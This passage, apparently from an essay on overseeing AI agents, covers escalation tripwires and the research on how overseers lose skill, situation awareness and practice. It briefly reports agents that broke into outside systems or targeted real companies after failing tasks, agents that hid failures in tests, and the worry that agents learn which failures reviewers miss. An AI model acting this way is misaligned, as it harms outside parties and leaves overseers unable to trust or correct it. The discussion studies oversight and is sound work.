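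Even with good records, a weekly inspection would have come too late for the worst of these incidents. Mythos 5's package spread in an hour, and the attack on Hugging Face began less than three days after the first message. Escalation therefore has to pause the agent as well as notify someone. Baum and colleagues list tripwires, uncertainty thresholds and planned hand-offs as possible triggers. A tripwire, such as contact with an unlisted system, does not depend on the agent's judgement. An uncertainty threshold is weaker because it often relies on the agent to report doubt. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation, so a rule telling it to ask when unsure might never have applied.

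An agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. Many of OpenAI's agents were given impossible exercises, and two of the models in Anthropic's July report turned to real companies after failing to reach their fictional targets. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. In Miller's decades-old scheme for delegation, most instructions let the machine report that it couldn't comply. Whoever sets the goal should treat that report as a legitimate result and see it promptly, because several in a day probably mean that the goal or the limits are wrong.

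A tripwire on single actions won't show that the agent has drifted from its purpose, so a person at the policy level also needs a measure of results, such as the research leader's count of refusals by group. The problem is harder for regulators. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight doesn't give regulators the tools to oversee agents effectively or intervene when necessary.

The research leader can test her limits before she relies on them. She could put a dummy manuscript in the group's folder, tell the agent to send it to her private address, and see whether the software blocks the attempt. She should repeat the test after every update, and give a deputy the authority to shut the agent down when she is away. If neither can respond to an alarm, the agent should stay paused until one of them can.

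## Do people keep the skill to oversee?

The research leader can judge an alarm or take over from a paused agent only if she knows how the work should be done. She learned that over years of answering her own mail, which her agent now answers for her.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but they no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice.

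Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only been monitoring a process may become a beginner again. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when they have less.

Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge thought people learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. She worried that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. If so, a new system can look safe for years, then become more dangerous as the former manual operators retire. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in,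 may need the most spending on training.

### Losing track of the situation

Skills usually fade slowly, but a person can lose track of a situation within minutes. Researchers use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If the research leader takes over her agent's mailbox after a month away, she still knows how to answer a journalist, but she doesn't know what the agent promised that journalist last week.

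Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the effect in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that decides by following rules, and varied how much control people kept. When the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much control people kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause of this loss was the shift from working with information to passively receiving it.

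In a later experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber found that people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them. People who hand over all the steps may therefore be less able to step in during an emergency.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known recent measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas and remove them before they turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Because they were taking part in a trial, they used the AI on some days and not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done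 without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of almost 28 years in practice.

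The study had no comparison group that never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex.

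Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become worse, with the AI making up only part of the loss. Or the patients or the workload may have changed while the AI helped as intended. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, they had lost the habit of looking hard, which should be easier to restore than the ability to recognise a growth.

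A Norwegian trial supports that more hopeful reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
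|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. So any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it.

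The two studies also counted different things. The Polish study included small adenomas, and its count of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Both results would fit a loss of skill mainly in finding small growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study, so the evidence that AI deskills doctors is still limited.

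### Programmers who never learn the skill

People who start out with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this for Anthropic with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a random half could use a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

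The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (0.74 standard deviations) and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

How people used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. Four participants who only pasted in its code averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway.

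Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm than a chat assistant, because agents require even less of the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly by having 54 computer science students build a small web game. One group had an agent that edited their code, and the other had a chatbot that gave only short generic examples. The students with the agent built more accurate games faster but understood their own code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They had little advantage left when they had to extend the game without the agent.

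Novices using the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. An employer who looked only at the code could not tell who was fit to review the agent's work.

Using AI can also improve people's later unaided work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. However, in trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

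Fan concludes that the outcome probably depends on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but notes that no experiment has randomly assigned this. Most of these experiments lasted only hours or weeks. One longer study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Practice habits that suggested reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on elite competition rosters. The study was observational, so weaker learners may have used AI more.

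### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine Bainbridge's argument with recent research on AI and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who rely on agents lose skill and touch with the work, so they take shortcuts when judging it. Developers may then train new models on these careless approvals, which would reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Agents might also learn which failures people tend to miss.

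The evidence differs a great deal from step to step:

| Step | Evidence from AI agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People lose the skill to do the work | No study over time | The Polish endoscopists, and older automation |
| They lose touch with the work they review | Developers' own reports, and the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment | Endsley and Kiris's navigation task |
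| They judge by shortcuts | Developers who trust a plan, or any code that passes its tests | Chatbot users who take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy |
| Careless approvals shape later models | None | Users who prefer chatbots that flatter them |
| Agents exploit what people miss | Tests in which agents hid failures, but not from a particular overseer | None |

The argument is therefore stronger about how well people understand their current task than about a lasting decline in their skill. To test for that decline, researchers would have to measure the same people's unaided skill before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work themselves.

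Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and asks them to authorise what it does, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are fair reasons not to wait for adaptation, but the Norwegian trial suggests that any loss of skill may be easier to reverse than Mitchell and colleagues fear.

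Their slogan is also wrong about why people lose practice. They lose it by handing over the work, and some ways of overseeing restore some of that practice. For example, a reviewer can practise while overseeing by solving one case in twenty before looking at the agent's answer.

### Does judging goals require practice with actions?

If people at the policy and constraint levels can judge the work well without doing it, losing the skill to do it matters much less. Baum and colleagues expect supervision to move mostly to planning beforehand and learning afterwards. Bainbridge would doubt that this is enough, since she warned that even a supervisor called in by an operator for help cannot take over without practising the relevant skills.

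Pilots offer the most direct evidence, because researchers can switch off their automation in a simulator. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots this way. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and deciding which navigation step came next. This is evidence against the idea that people can hand over the steps and keep their judgement, although these judgements were about the next few minutes, not about where the airline should fly.

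The evidence from senior doctors is mainly about the action level. The Polish and Norwegian studies measured how well they found growths. Neither study tested how well they decided who needed a colonoscopy or when to stop treatment, and a doctor could remain just as good at those decisions while getting worse at finding growths.

Managers are the best example for the view that people can oversee work without practising it. Plenty of hospital directors have not treated a patient for years and still set sensible priorities. But there is little experimental evidence about managers, and they have help that an agent's supervisor may lack. A director can ask a surgeon who operated this morning whether a new rule will work. If agents do all the operating, nobody at the hospital will have that recent experience. Many managers also did the work themselves before they supervised it, so they too may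 be relying on old skills.

People probably keep the skill to set goals more easily than the skill to set limits. The research leader can still decide that students come before journalists even if she never answers another email herself, as long as she keeps talking to her students. To write good limits, she has to know how a reply can go wrong, and that knowledge goes out of date as people start asking for different things. Reviewing the agent's work takes still more practical knowledge. Among the students who used Balepur and colleagues' agent, those who already knew more about web programming understood the resulting code better.

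Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude fits this division. It shows that a person can direct work they could not have done alone, but not that someone who had never proved a theorem could have directed it.

### Ways to keep the skill

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. In the engine-fault experiments on adaptive automation, a ten-minute manual period improved people's monitoring afterwards, but the experiments measured attention, not lasting skill. Manual work also gives people little practice with rare problems. If the research leader answers 36 messages by hand each week and one in a thousand raises a very unusual problem, she will see such a problem about every six months.

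People may also skip the manual work. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite clearer warnings. These were crowd workers with little reason to care about learning, but a busy employee with easy access to an agent faces a similar temptation.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Moving from one monitoring job to another may rest a person's attention, but it gives no practice in doing the work. The Polish study also gives reason to doubt that alternating between work with and without AI preserves skill. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, so if the AI caused the drop, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

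Simulated failures can give people practice with the rare cases that routine work lacks. Bainbridge thought a simple simulator was enough to teach a process's basic behavior, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. For the research leader, a simulation could mean spending an afternoon working through last year's most difficult messages and a few invented ones.

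Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's live work, and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted, and making sure those errors never take effect, might avoid this loss of trust. Planted errors can reveal a loss of skill, but people still need practice to regain it. Mitchell and colleagues add that an employer could misuse the results to rate staff.

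Recent experiments best support forming a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, although much of the evidence is indirect. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Their performance seemed to depend more on how much they had kept reasoning independently than on how often they had asked for help. Fan also describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. A standard GPT-4 tutor lowered their later exam scores by 17%, while a version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable harm.

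But thinking first takes time, so it suits only the few decisions that reach a person. People may also resist it. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment preferred the agent even though they reported understanding their code less well.

These remedies mostly help people who already have the skill. If the research leader's next deputy has never run a correspondence by hand, they could do so for a term before taking charge of the agent. The results on programmers make this a reasonable precaution, but nobody has tested whether people who learn the work this way are better at catching an agent's mistakes.
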